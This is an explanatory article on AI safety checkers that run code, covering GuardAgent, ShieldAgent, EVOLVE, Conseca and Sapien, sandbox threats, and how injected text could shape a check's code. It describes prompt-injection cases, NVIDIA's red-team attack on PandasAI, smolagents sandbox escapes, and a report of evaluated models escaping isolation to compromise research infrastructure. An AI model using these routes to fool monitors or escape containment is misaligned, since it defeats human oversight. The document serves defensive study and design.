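# When a safety checker runs code written by a model

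## Which safety checkers run code, and what could hostile code reach?

Organisations that deploy AI models usually also run software that judges what the models write or do. A filter may block dangerous answers, a grader may score solutions during training, and a monitor may stop an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a database) before it takes a forbidden step. Any such system is a checker. The AI system it judges is the watched agent, and the result it returns (allow, block or a score) is the verdict.

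Many checkers only read their input. Llama Guard, for example, is a language model that takes in a prompt or a reply and returns a label. Others run a program to reach their verdict. GuardAgent, for example, turns a written safety rule into code and runs that code against the agent's actions. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions such controls check, lists both kinds among current guardrails. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) draws the same contrast, with the classifier Qwen3Guard as an example of a checker that only reads.

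Code is attractive for checking outputs because it costs little to run and gives the same answer each time. Tobias (2026), in *Designing the runtime for Langfuse code evaluators*, describes work on Langfuse, a platform that records and scores what AI applications do. He points out that many of the things teams want to check, such as whether an output is well-formed or matches an expected value, require no judgement, and that using a model to check them is expensive and unpredictable. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide also recommends code over a model when scoring has to be deterministic. But somebody has to write the code and the checker has to run it, which raises the old computer security problem of how to run a program without trusting it.

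Code is untrusted when the people running it cannot vouch that it is free of mistakes and malice. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), an OpenAI paper on an early programming model, warned that the intent behind public programs is unknown and that programs written by models are often wrong. The host process is the running program that contains the checker, along with its memory, files and credentials. A trust boundary separates the host process from the untrusted code. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* treats such a boundary as a logical line between parts of a system, and a careful designer assumes that anything crossing it may be hostile. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines the *attack surface* as every point on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. A sandbox is meant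 to enforce the trust boundary. NIST's *Sandbox* entry gives several meanings, and the relevant one is a restricted environment that keeps possibly malicious software away from every resource it is not authorised to use. A disclosed hole in a sandbox usually gets a CVE ID, which the CVE Program's *Terminology* page describes as a unique identifier for one specific vulnerability.

### Three ways for code to get in

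Checkers that run code differ mainly in where the code comes from.

| Arrangement | Who writes the code | Who else may shape it | Where it runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model-written check | A language model inside the checker | Anyone whose text that model reads: the operator, the agent's user, the watched agent, and outsiders whose words the agent has picked up | A code interpreter that the checker calls |
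| Supplied check | An operator, a customer or a member of a customer's team | Anyone who takes over that person's account, or whose code that person copied | The guardrail's own server, or a separate sandbox |
| Executed output | The watched agent itself | Whoever trained the model or wrote its prompt | The grader's test environment |

*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is the standard example of a model-written check. It gives a language model the safety rules, a description of the watched agent, the user's request and the agent's log, and has the model write a check that then runs in Python. If the agent browses the web, its log can contain text written by strangers. In *VeriGuard* (2025), a model writes a policy function from a plain-language request and a specification of the agent, and the system verifies the function against stated conditions before enforcing it. How much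 outside text can get into that function depends on what goes into the specification.

Supplied checks are more ordinary, and several commercial products offer them. LiteLLM is a proxy, a server that passes requests between applications and model providers. Its *Custom Code Guardrail* page describes how an operator writes a short function that the proxy runs on requests or responses to allow, flag, block or alter them. LangChain's *Set up online code evaluators* guide has users write Python or JavaScript that scores records of live traffic. Arize's *Code Evaluators* (2026) announcement describes similar evaluators for experiments, which run on the server in an isolated sandbox. Microsoft and OpenAI's *Graders* both run customers' Python to score a model during training, in a restricted environment without network access. OpenAI is now retiring *Graders*.

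In all of these products, the check reads the watched agent's text as data, not as part of its program. A hostile web page might therefore cause a supplied check to give a wrong answer, but it can't change the check's code. The risk comes from whoever writes the check, and platforms differ widely in how well they know those people. The operator of a LiteLLM proxy normally writes code for a machine they already control. Langfuse accepts code from its customers at large, so, in Tobias's words, "effectively anybody can run untrusted code" next to data from thousands of other teams. The Langfuse *code evaluators* documentation tells organisations that run the feature on their own machines to sandbox even code written by their own project members.

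Executed output is code that the checker runs in order to judge it. The simplest case is a programming benchmark, where a model writes a function and the grader runs it against a set of tests. OpenAI's *human-eval*, the public harness for the benchmark in the 2021 paper, comes with a warning that it exists to run untrusted model-generated code. Its developers disabled the line that runs the code so that users have to read the warning before they enable it. Training uses the same arrangement on a larger scale. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) and the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) each describe a purpose-built sandbox that runs a model's programs so that the test results can be used to train the model.

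*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model could come to write hostile code: a developer deliberately trains it to insert malicious code, a user manipulates its input, or poorly chosen training data teaches it insecure habits. The paper also reports anecdotally that researchers sometimes run model-written code directly on a personal laptop with few or no protections.

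The arrangements can overlap. A customer's Python grader that compares an answer with a reference is only a supplied check. If the same grader also runs the answer as a program, two pieces of untrusted code are running, the customer's and the model's, and they may well share a sandbox.

### What hostile code could affect

A program normally has ambient authority, which means it has all the rights of the process or account it runs in, whether or not it needs them. Hostile code running in a checker's host process can therefore reach valuable credentials. In LiteLLM's sample configuration, for instance, the proxy reads the key for a paid model service from its own environment. Langfuse decided against running customers' code inside its own process because of this risk. Tobias argues that a single bug in the restrictions would put an attacker in the environment that holds the company's service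 credentials, its network access and other customers' data, with no second boundary to stop them.

Langfuse released code evaluators in late May 2026, running them in small virtual machines rented from Amazon's cloud. Within days, a security researcher reported that database credentials could leak through a check's results. Langfuse had put no database credentials in the environment, but it had overlooked that Amazon automatically places credentials for the function's own role there. Some hours later, somebody was using those credentials from an outside address, but Amazon refused every request. The code had obtained a credential, and the harm stayed small only because Langfuse had already limited the role to writing logs. This is the company's own account of the incident, but it is unusually specific and includes the company's mistake.

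Rabin and colleagues compiled a checklist for test environments of 51 things that hostile code might attempt on a Linux machine. Nineteen involve reading information about the system, its directories and its files, seventeen involve changing files or permissions, and eight involve contacting the outside world. The other seven are destructive or disruptive, such as filling the disk, taking administrator rights or shutting the machine down. They ran the list against an installation of Dyff, an open-source framework for assessing AI systems. Most of the protections held, but the sandboxed code could see environment variables that called for a second look. A successful attempt doesn't always reveal a vulnerability, since a program may legitimately need to know the time zone, for example. The hazard also extends beyond benchmarks of this kind. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*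 (2026) recounts that models undergoing cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 got past their isolation and compromised parts of the company's internal research infrastructure.

A checker also needs access to the data it reviews. A LiteLLM guardrail receives the text, images and tool calls passing through the proxy, along with identifiers for the user and the team. It can also send web requests to public addresses, because some operators want to consult an outside moderation service. Hostile guardrail code could therefore leak a private conversation using only the permissions it already has. LangChain's evaluators have no internet access, so hostile code running in them could not send data out directly. The potential harm also depends on whose code is running and whose data it can reach. Langfuse lets two checks from the same project share a virtual machine, on the grounds that they can learn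 only what members of that project can already see. It uses separate machines for different projects.

A sandbox can't protect the verdict from a hostile check, because the check itself returns the verdict. Whether a model or a customer wrote it, a hostile check can return "allow" or a perfect score every time, and from the outside it will look like a check that found nothing wrong. When the checker instead runs a model's output as a program, the verdict is supposed to come from the tests, without any influence from the program. The danger is that the program reaches the tests or the scoring code. In training, a wrong score misleads readers and also affects what the model learns.

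Hostile code can also stop a checker from working by looping forever or using up all the memory, and badly written code can do the same by accident. A checker can be designed to fail open, which means it lets the action through when a check crashes or times out, or to fail closed, which means it blocks the action. LiteLLM fails the request when a guardrail exceeds its time limit, so it fails closed in that case. But its documentation includes an example guardrail that calls an outside moderation service and allows the request if that call fails. A comment in the example leaves this decision to the operator, but an operator who copies the code unchanged gets a guardrail that fails open whenever the service is down.

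Grading systems tend to record their own failures as scores. OpenAI's Python graders give 0 when the grading code throws an error, however good the answer is. Microsoft warns that too many errors will make the whole training job fail. The Skywork team found that under one setup its sandbox could crash and produce incorrect test results, even without an attacker.

### Checkers that only read

A checker that reads text and returns a label faces fewer risks than one that runs code. The main risk is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in its input that came from an untrusted source. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application,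 and the model does so. He argues that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, because a language model only predicts the next piece of text and has no built-in separation between instructions and data.

The recruiter ends up with a bad score, which may matter a great deal, but nothing in the CV has run as a program. The candidate has not obtained the recruiter's passwords or the other applicants' files, and the damage is limited to what the recruiter does with the score. A text classifier does not run what it reads as code, although the software around it can have bugs.

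David C also says that the harm from prompt injection grows with the tools a model can use, up to the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. A code interpreter is a very general tool, so by that reasoning, letting a judging model write and run its own checks raises the maximum harm from a successful injection, unless the sandbox reduces it. The same article recommends fixed, non-AI safeguards as the better defence, which is an argument for checking with code. But a check written by a model only partly fits that advice because, although it runs as predictably as any program, outsiders may be able to influence the model that writes it.

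### Why evidence does not carry over by itself

Reports of broken checkers are easy to misread because each one covers both how somebody got hostile code into the checker and what the code could do once it was there. If two products use the same sandbox with the same settings, a hole in one is probably a hole in the other, whoever wrote the code. How the code got in, however, is specific to the way that particular checker was set up.

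LiteLLM had a flaw that let guardrail code take over the whole proxy process, but according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026) advisory, exploiting it in a default setup required an administrator's credential. NIST's *CVE-2026-27952 Detail* page records a sandbox escape in Agenta, another platform for building AI applications, that logged-in users could exploit. In both cases, the attacker could write the code directly and try again after each failure. Someone who plants text on a web page to steer a model-written check has to get that text into the agent's log and then get the model to write harmful code because of it. The two cases are therefore good evidence about those sandboxes but weak evidence that this indirect attack would succeed.

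Reassuring evidence has the same limits. If a grader has run millions of clumsy, student-like programs without incident in a throwaway environment containing only test data, we learn very little about the safety of a guardrail that checks live traffic and holds the keys to a company's model accounts.

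## How does a model write and run a safety check?

In GuardAgent, a language model writes a new checking program for every case. Xiang and colleagues tested it by having it check two agents. EHRAgent answers questions about intensive-care patients by writing code that searches ten hospital databases, and SeeAct carries out tasks on websites by choosing what to click or type. The hospital rules list the databases and columns that a physician, a nurse or an administrator may see. The web rules restrict what particular users may do. For example, someone without a driving licence may not rent a car.

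### From an English rule to a verdict

GuardAgent starts from four texts. The operator writes the safety requests and a specification that explains how to read the watched agent's logs, both in ordinary English. The other two texts, the agent's input (in the hospital, the user's role and question) and its log, change with every case. EHRAgent's log already contains the answer to the question, so a denial keeps the answer from the user but comes too late to stop the database search.

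Xiang and colleagues thought these texts alone were too hard for existing models to work from, so they added a memory of past cases. Each case holds an earlier input and log, with the plan and code that went with them. The researchers wrote the first cases by hand. GuardAgent retrieves the cases closest to the current one by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. This measures similarity in spelling, not meaning, but it seems to work well enough. The main experiments used one past case on the hospital test and three on the web test. When the researchers had GuardAgent retrieve the least similar cases instead, accuracy with GPT-4 fell from 98.7% to 98.1% on the hospital test and from 90.0% to 84.0% on the web test.

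The model then writes a plan. In the hand-written cases, a plan has four steps: identify the kind of rule, pick out the part that applies to this user, summarise what the agent did, and say how code should compare the two. A second prompt turns the plan into code, and an interpreter runs it. In the paper's notation:

```
C = LLM( I_c(F), D_1, ..., D_k, I_i, I_o, P )
(O_l, O_d) = E( C, F )
```

`C` is the code of the check, and `LLM` is the language model that writes it. `F` is a list of functions the code may call, and `I_c(F)` is the instruction that presents this list to the model. `D_1` to `D_k` are the retrieved cases, `I_i` and `I_o` are the watched agent's input and log, and `P` is the plan. In the second line, `E` is the engine that executes the code, Python by default. It returns a label `O_l`, which is 0 to allow and 1 to deny, and the detailed reasons `O_d`, such as the databases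 the user may not see. In the first line, the agent's input and log go directly into the prompt that produces the code.

The function list in these experiments had two functions. One compares the databases a query needs with those the user may see, and the other compares a user's profile with a set of conditions. The model therefore mostly fills in the data and calls the right function. Operators can upload more functions, so a GuardAgent installation may run supplied code and model-written code together.

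The prompt tells the model to use only the listed functions, because otherwise it tends to call functions that don't exist. The paper describes nothing in the interpreter that enforces this instruction. When Xiang and colleagues removed the functions and the example code, GPT-4 defined its own functions or wrote out the steps directly. They reasonably present this as a sign of adaptability, but it also means that the function list can't replace a security allow-list.

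If the code crashes, GuardAgent gives the error message to a language model and asks for a repair, up to three times. With the functions and past cases in place, all of GPT-4's hospital checks ran at the first attempt. Without them, 90.8% ran at the first attempt and 93.7% after repair, and the accuracy of the verdicts dropped from 98.7% to 90.8%. Xiang and colleagues attribute 15 of the 29 crashes to type errors, 11 to references to names that didn't exist and three to syntax errors. Repair fixed eight of the name errors and one type error. A mistake in the logic doesn't trigger a repair, because the code runs normally and returns the wrong answer.

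GuardAgent produces a verdict only if the code runs, and it doesn't specify what the operator should do when attempts to repair the code fail. The experiments counted a denial only if the denial message appeared, so a check that crashed without printing anything would have counted as permission.

Xiang and colleagues say almost nothing about containing the code. They describe execution as a call to an "external engine", and neither the main text nor the appendices discuss a sandbox. Their plans for future work include having an agent create the callable functions itself, which would increase the amount of model-written code. The plans don't include isolating the code. An operator could put the engine in a sandbox without changing the rest of the design.

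### The nurse and the diagnosis database

In one of the paper's cases, a nurse asks a question that EHRAgent can answer only by reading both the medication and diagnosis databases. The rules let nurses see the medication database but not the diagnosis database.

Xiang and colleagues first gave the case to a model that had the same rules and a worked example but wrote no code. The model listed the databases open to nurses and, in the paper's word, "considerately" added the diagnosis database. The list then included everything the query needed, so the model granted access.

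In GuardAgent, the model wrote two Python dictionaries that map databases to their columns. The first listed what nurses may see, and the second listed what the query needed. The comparison function then checked each database in the second dictionary against the first. It denies access if a database is missing from the first dictionary, or if the query needs a column that the first dictionary doesn't list for that database. The medication database passed, but the diagnosis database was missing from the first dictionary, so the function denied access and reported diagnosis as the problem.

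The function cannot grant access on the grounds that a nurse probably ought to know the diagnosis. But the model still had to copy the list of permitted databases into the first dictionary, and if it had added diagnosis there, the code would have granted access too. Copying a list is a narrower task than judging a request, which may be why GuardAgent got this right, but one case can't establish that. It also isn't clear why the model should copy the list each time, since the permissions don't change between queries and an operator could store them once as data.

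In another case, administrators are allowed to see a column called `patientunitstayid` in the patient database, but a vital signs database that is closed to them has a column with the same name. GPT-4 without code failed to mark the second column as forbidden. GuardAgent's dictionaries list each column under its own database, so the two can't be confused.

### How accurate were the checks?

For the hospital test, Xiang and colleagues built a set of 316 examples, of which 154 should be allowed and 162 denied. Clinicians reviewed ChatGPT's suggestions for who should have access to what. The web test has 200 examples, half of which violate one of six rules. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts with and without generated code.

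| Model | Hospital, prompt only | Hospital, GuardAgent | Web, prompt only | Web, GuardAgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.1 | 98.4 | 76.5 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.7 | 98.4 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4 | 99.1 | 80.5 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4 | 97.5 | 98.7 | 82.5 | 90.0 |

Generated code improved every model's accuracy on both tests, but accuracy gives equal weight to a wrong denial and a missed violation. On the hospital test, GuardAgent with GPT-4 caught 158 of 162 violations, calculated from the paper's percentages, and made no wrong denials. GPT-4 without code caught all 162 but wrongly denied about eight permitted requests. A hospital might well prefer the less accurate plain prompt, because the checker with code let four forbidden requests through.

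The advantage of code is clearer in the web test. GuardAgent with GPT-4 caught 80 of the 100 violations, compared with 65 for GPT-4 alone, and neither wrongly denied anything. Most of the trouble was with a rule about searching for films, music and videos, which GPT-4 often failed to identify as relevant to the task. Llama 3.3 caught 94 violations but wrongly denied about eight permitted actions.

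Xiang and colleagues also tried simpler defences. Llama Guard 3 caught only 2% to 3% of violations, which is unsurprising because its developers trained it to detect harmful content, not breaches of a hospital's access rules. They also tried putting the rules in the watched agent's own prompt. With GPT-4, this gave 81.0% accuracy on the hospital test but left the agent able to answer only 3.2% of permitted questions correctly. A separate checker avoids that problem because it doesn't change the agent's prompt. The paper reports that GuardAgent caused no loss of task performance in any setting, but this can't be quite right because the paper's own definition counts a wrong denial as a loss.

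All of these results come from old models, and it is doubtful how much of the advantage remains with newer ones. In *AGrail*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same two tests without generated code. On the web test, GPT-4o scored 96.0% with no worked example and 99.0% with one, and Claude scored 93.3% and 94.3%. All four scores are above GuardAgent's 90.0%, so better models made up the whole gap on this test without code. On the hospital test, the two models scored between 92.1% and 97.9%, below GuardAgent's 98.7%. GuardAgent's scores are for GPT-4, however, and these numbers don't show how it would do with GPT-4o.

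AGrail uses one model to propose a list of checks in words and a second to either reason through each check or call a tool for it. The system keeps useful checks in memory for similar actions later. With GPT-4o, it scored 98.4% on the web test and 97.8% on the hospital test, so a checker can do well on these tasks without writing a new program each time.

The tests also provide little evidence about hostile conditions. Xiang and colleagues built both test sets from tasks that the watched agents had already carried out correctly, then added user roles or profiles that made some of the tasks forbidden. The checker applied rules to honest logs.

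### ShieldAgent prepares the rules in advance

GuardAgent interprets the English rules afresh for every action. *SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) describes ShieldAgent, which does much of that work before the watched agent starts. GPT-4o reads policy documents, such as the EU AI Act or a company handbook, extracts individual policies and translates them into linear temporal logic. Under one rule derived from the handbook of the software company GitLab, the agent must not delete confidential data unless the user has authorised the action. Such a rule is made up of statements called predicates ("the data is confidential", "the user has authorised this", "the agent deletes the data"), each of which is either true or false at a given step. The logic can also express order, for instance that one thing must stay true until another happens.

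Further rounds of prompting split vague rules into concrete ones and merge duplicates, and human experts can correct the result. ShieldAgent then groups the rules by the action they govern, so that it retrieves only the rules relevant to deletion when an agent tries to delete data.

When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent finds the relevant rules and plans how to check whether each predicate in them is true. It can search the agent's history, ask a small model a yes-or-no question or call a content-moderation service. Once it has these truth values, a language model writes model-checking code, which tests whether a sequence of states satisfies a logical formula. The code can use an existing verification tool such as Stormpy.

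The final verdict is softer than the word "verification" suggests. Chen and colleagues expected some extracted rules to be wrong, and treating every rule as absolute would block too many harmless actions. They therefore give each rule a weight, learned from examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, and compare two possible worlds: one in which the agent acts and one in which it does not. The probability of each world is

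```
P = (1/Z) · exp( sum of the weights of the rules that hold in that world )
```

where `Z` scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. ShieldAgent allows the action if P(act) − P(not act) is at least a threshold ε, which the operator sets.

Suppose the deletion rule is the only one that applies and has a weight of 2. The data is confidential and nobody has authorised the deletion. Deleting the data breaks the rule, so that world scores exp(0) = 1. Leaving it alone satisfies the rule, so that world scores exp(2), about 7.4. Scaled to sum to 1, these scores give probabilities of roughly 0.12 and 0.88, a difference of −0.76. With ε at zero, ShieldAgent blocks the deletion. If the user had authorised it, both worlds would satisfy the rule, the difference would be zero and the deletion would go ahead. The arithmetic is exact, but it may rely on a model's judgement that the data is confidential.

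Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on 1,555 safe and 1,555 unsafe records of web agents at work. They produced the unsafe ones by attacking an agent through its memory or the web pages it visited. ShieldAgent judged 90.4% of records correctly for the memory attacks and 91.7% for the web-page attacks. GuardAgent scored 81.4% and 84.8%, and GPT-4o, given the full policy in a single prompt, scored 73.3% and 75.8%. The gap was wider when the checker also had to name the rules the agent had broken. ShieldAgent found about 90% of them on average, GuardAgent 63% and GPT-4o 31.5%.

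The paper's headline improvement of 11.3% over earlier methods should be treated with caution, because another passage gives 10.2% for a comparison with a method that queries GPT-4o about each rule in turn. The gain over GuardAgent, which did better than that method on average, is about eight percentage points. On AgentHarm, an existing set of harmful tasks, ShieldAgent scored 86.9%, compared with 78.4% for GuardAgent and 76.9% for the single prompt. According to the caption to the detailed AgentHarm results, the numbers have been "slightly perturbed" by 0.1. This is unusual and the caption doesn't explain it, but a change of that size wouldn't affect the ranking.

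The results were more sobering in a trial where each checker reviewed the agent's steps and gave feedback while the agent worked. Chen and colleagues measured how often the tasks the agent completed also complied with policy. On GitLab tasks, compliance rose from 22.8% without a checker to 36.1% with GuardAgent and 50.7% with ShieldAgent. Even with ShieldAgent, about half of the completed tasks broke a rule.

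### What code adds to a model's judgement

If newer models can match GuardAgent's accuracy without code, the case for code has to rest on other things.

The usual reason to check with code is repeatability, but GuardAgent writes a new program for each action, so only the execution is repeatable. The researchers set the model's temperature to zero to reduce random variation in its output, but a slightly different log could still lead to a different program. To make the whole check repeatable, an operator has to keep it and reuse it. ShieldAgent keeps and reuses its rules, and VeriGuard keeps and reuses an entire policy function.

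Code is also better at exact comparison, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. Xiang and colleagues measured how often a checker both denied a forbidden hospital request and listed every forbidden database and column. GPT-4 did both for 67.9% of these requests without code and 97.5% with it. A model may recognize that something is wrong but still miss items in a long list, an error that a set comparison in code avoids.

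But exact code can only apply the rule it is given. One of the web rules printed in the paper appears to contain a mistake. Its condition for booking a flight requires the vaccination field to be false, but the message beside it says that unvaccinated users cannot book. Code that followed the printed condition would turn away vaccinated users instead. GuardAgent did well on this rule, so either the mistake is only in the printed version or the model inferred the intended rule.

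The third advantage is that an operator can inspect and rerun the check. If GuardAgent wrongly lets a nurse see a diagnosis, the operator can open the first dictionary to find out whether the model added a database that the rules don't allow, then correct the entry and run the program again. A model's written explanation can be useful, but nobody can run it to test whether it leads to the verdict.

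How much of a check can be inspected depends on what the model puts into the code. Xiang and colleagues also tested GuardAgent on multiple-choice questions with invented rules, one of which excluded any options that share a word. For a question about what makes someone a nomad, the options included "have no home" and "have no car". GuardAgent correctly rejected the first, while GPT-4 without code missed the repeated words. GuardAgent's model had spotted the overlap while writing its plan. The program it then generated did not compare the options and contained only a list of forbidden option letters and a look-up. Rerunning that program would repeat the model's judgement without testing it. GuardAgent got 74 of the 80 questions right, against 66 for GPT-4 alone. In all six failures, the model had not connected the question with a rule that applied.

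Getting these advantages takes time because a model has to write code for every action, although the code itself runs quickly. With GPT-4, Xiang and colleagues found that a GuardAgent check took 45.4 seconds on average on the hospital test, compared with 8.5 seconds for a prompt without code and 31.9 seconds for EHRAgent's own work. With Llama 3, the check took 10.1 seconds. ShieldAgent took a little over half a minute per record, about five times as long as the single prompt.

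Models may also write code without being asked. Xiang and colleagues removed every instruction about code from the hospital prompt, and GPT-4 still wrote a program for 68% of the examples, although most of the programs would not run. When they also rewrote the permission lists as ordinary sentences, the share fell only to 62%.

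## How can outside text shape the code of a check?

Suppose a web agent such as SeeAct is booking a hotel while GuardAgent checks what it does. SeeAct's log describes the page on the screen, and an example log printed by Xiang and colleagues lists the page's buttons and input fields. The website's developer chose the wording of those buttons. GuardAgent puts the log into a prompt that asks a model to write a Python program, then runs the program. The developer's words are therefore part of the model's input, although the developer can't write any of the code directly.

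The owner's influence follows from the design, but we can't tell from the design alone whether the owner could use it to make the model write harmful code.

### The routes into GuardAgent's code

| Route | Whose text it can carry |
| --- | --- |
| The watched agent's input | The agent's user |
| The watched agent's log | The watched agent, and the authors of any pages, records or messages it has read |
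| Stored cases | Anyone whose text was in an earlier input or log |
| Error messages during repair | Anyone whose text the failing program was handling |
| Uploaded functions | The operator, or whoever wrote the code that the operator copied |

Even if the log were removed from the code prompt, its text could still shape the code, because the model reads the log to write the plan, and the plan also goes into the code prompt.

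In the hospital test, the check restricts the access of the user who types the question. The hospital has most reason to distrust this user's text, but the text goes straight into the prompt. The log has a similar problem if the watched agent is misbehaving, because the agent writes its own reasoning there.

A single log could influence later checks through stored cases, which GuardAgent's memory returns as examples in later prompts. If an operator saves live cases, text from one user's session could help shape the checks on another's. The experiments provide little evidence about this because Xiang and colleagues filled the memory with a few cases they had written themselves. Three of them had also co-written *AgentPoison*, a 2024 paper on attacking agents through their memories. The GuardAgent paper cites it but doesn't discuss whether GuardAgent's memory has the same weakness.

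Error messages give the model little new text in GuardAgent, where it has already seen the log. They matter more in a design meant to keep case text away from the model. A Python error often includes the value that caused it, so a repair step that returns the full message can put case text into the prompt.

Uploaded functions are supplied code, so nobody has to fool a model, and the protection lies in controlling who may upload.

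### Checks that outlive their case

A GuardAgent program normally judges one case. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system that keeps its programs and reuses them. A model reads the user's request and the agent's intended actions, names the risk and writes a Python function to detect it. Another step looks for a similar function in a library and merges the two. In one run over 252 records, the library grew from 21 functions to 84, and by the end EVOLVE was reusing existing functions about 82% of the time.

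EVOLVE puts the request and the actions in the prompt that produces the function, and also passes them to the function as its two arguments. As arguments, they can change the answer to one case, but in the prompt they can change the function itself, which may then judge other people's requests. EVOLVE also adds newly discovered risks to a list that goes into later prompts, so a case can have some influence on later checks even if its function never enters the library.

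### What attackers have managed elsewhere

NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* argues that code written by a model is untrusted because the model is following instructions from an untrusted input.

NVIDIA's red team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems, worded a request to an internal analytics tool so that its model wrote code that ran commands on the machine. The tool used PandasAI, a library that turns a question about data into Python and runs it. PandasAI filtered the code for dangerous operations, but the testers could still reach them through other libraries that the permitted ones had loaded. The request also had to get past a guardrail prompt and a step that extracted parts of it before it reached the model writing the code.

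An outside researcher reported the problem publicly in April 2023. NVIDIA reported further problems in June 2024 and showed in November that the library's first fixes were incomplete. The flaw received its identifier, CVE-2024-12366, in February 2025.

A second case comes from smolagents, a Hugging Face library for building agents that write Python. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the library's local Python sandbox did not fully check access to certain special attributes of Python objects, so hostile code could escape. The attack requires a prompt injection to trick the agent into writing that code, according to the entry, which rates the vulnerability's severity at 7.6 out of 10 and lists version 1.21.0 as the fix. GitLab's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) describes another escape from the same sandbox, disclosed less than six weeks earlier.

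The smolagents case is weaker evidence about injection than the PandasAI work, in which NVIDIA carried out the whole attack, from text to running commands. JFrog's *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* (2025), the discoverer's own advisory, hands code directly to the executor without involving a model. It shows that the sandbox failed but assumes that an attacker could get a model to write the code. The official record, MITRE's *Sandbox escape in smolagents Local Python execution environment via dunder attributes* (2025), listed no known exploitation on the day of publication.

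Even so, PandasAI differs from a checker in ways that probably favour the attacker. Its model writes whatever code a question requires, and the person asking can retry after a failure. GuardAgent's model receives the log as material to examine, along with fixed instructions, worked examples and two functions to fill in. This setup probably makes an injection harder, but Xiang and colleagues didn't measure by how much.

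The papers on GuardAgent and EVOLVE report no case in which injected text changed the code of a check, but this is only mildly reassuring because neither describes an experiment designed to produce one. In the closest test, GuardAgent correctly judged most of Chen and colleagues' records of attacked web agents, so hostile text in a log doesn't routinely cause wrong verdicts. But the attacks targeted the web agents, and the researchers scored GuardAgent's verdicts, which don't show whether the text had changed its code.

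Yang and colleagues rewrote the requests in 50 risky records using four known ways of getting harmful requests past a model. EVOLVE still flagged all the records under one method, and 94% and 92% under two others. Those are good detection rates, but this test, too, measured only verdicts, and every record was risky, so a check that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

### Writing the check before the case arrives

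The most direct defense is to keep untrusted text out of the prompt. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) propose a system called Conseca that does this. They accept that an attacker who controls part of the context can influence a model that writes rules from it. Conseca therefore gives its model only the user's request, the tool documentation and any other context the developer has marked as trusted. The model writes the rules before the agent starts work, and ordinary code enforces them.

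Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that even an email address can be long enough to hold an instruction. Their prototype still trusts email addresses and the names of files and directories, because these help the model write tighter rules. A stranger may have named a file that arrived as an attachment, so the trusted context in a real deployment could contain some outside text.

The two researchers later worked on *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Sapien's model also works from the user's request and the tool documentation, but it can write Python functions as part of the rules, which lets a rule use information that the agent finds later. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay an invoice from a company called Acme, the rules can require the agent to read the invoice list first, pay only Acme and pay an amount that appears in the list. The rule receives the invoice data as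 what programmers call a value, so the text of an invoice can change the number in the comparison but not the comparison itself.

The same approach would suit much of GuardAgent's hospital test. A model could write one function that takes a role and a list of databases, and an operator could review it and use it for every query. Something would still have to extract the list of databases from the log. If a model did that, hostile text could make the model leave out a database and cause a wrong verdict, but the text couldn't add operations to the function.

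Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on AgentDojo, a set of 97 short tasks such as banking and handling email. Depending on the model, agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer tasks than unrestricted agents. The researchers then assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the rules would permit the attacker's goal. Sapien's rules blocked 93% to 95% of 949 combinations of task and attack. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, they blocked 65% of 212 attacks, compared with 32% for a simple list of permitted tools. These figures depend on the model having written the initial rules faithfully. That is more plausible than it would be for GuardAgent, because the prompt for writing those rules contains no runtime data, but it requires trusting whoever wrote the tool documentation.

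A model that writes checks in advance has to predict what the data will look like. In one AgentDojo task, the user's request named the "London Luxury Hotel" but the database called it "London Luxury", so a rule that looked for the full name blocked a legitimate action. Luo and colleagues similarly object that Conseca relies on manually specified context, which may leave out critical information. Their system, AGrail, adapts its checks as it runs.

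EVOLVE gives a rough idea of what an operator might lose by no longer writing checks for each case. Yang and colleagues ran the full system over 252 records, froze the resulting library of functions, and gave it to GPT-4o to judge the same records. GPT-4o's accuracy was 78.2% with the library and 62.7% without it. The full system, which kept writing and merging functions as it worked, had reached 94.4%. It also had additional review steps, so the new functions can't account for the whole difference, but the frozen library did noticeably worse even on the cases that had produced it.

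Generating rules in advance saves time when a task has many steps. Sapien took between 43 and 100 seconds to write the rules for an AgentDojo task, and each ordinary check then took less than a millisecond. GuardAgent took a comparable amount of time on every check, though it used GPT-4, an older model.

### When the instructions are in the untrusted text

Some requests can't be turned into rules in advance. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list kept on a web page, nobody can know which tools the agent needs until it has read the page. Tsai and Bagdasarian list this kind of request as a fundamental limit of Conseca.

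Sapien handles this by leaving a gap in the rules until the agent has fetched the page. It then gives the page's text to the rule-writing model, which fills the gap. Tiffany and colleagues argue that this respects the user's wishes, because the user has delegated the instructions to the page, and that the new rules are still stricter than letting the agent do anything. Both points are fair, but the page's author can now influence the rules. The researchers acknowledge this in their security tests by assuming that rules written from attacker-controlled text permit every tool call.

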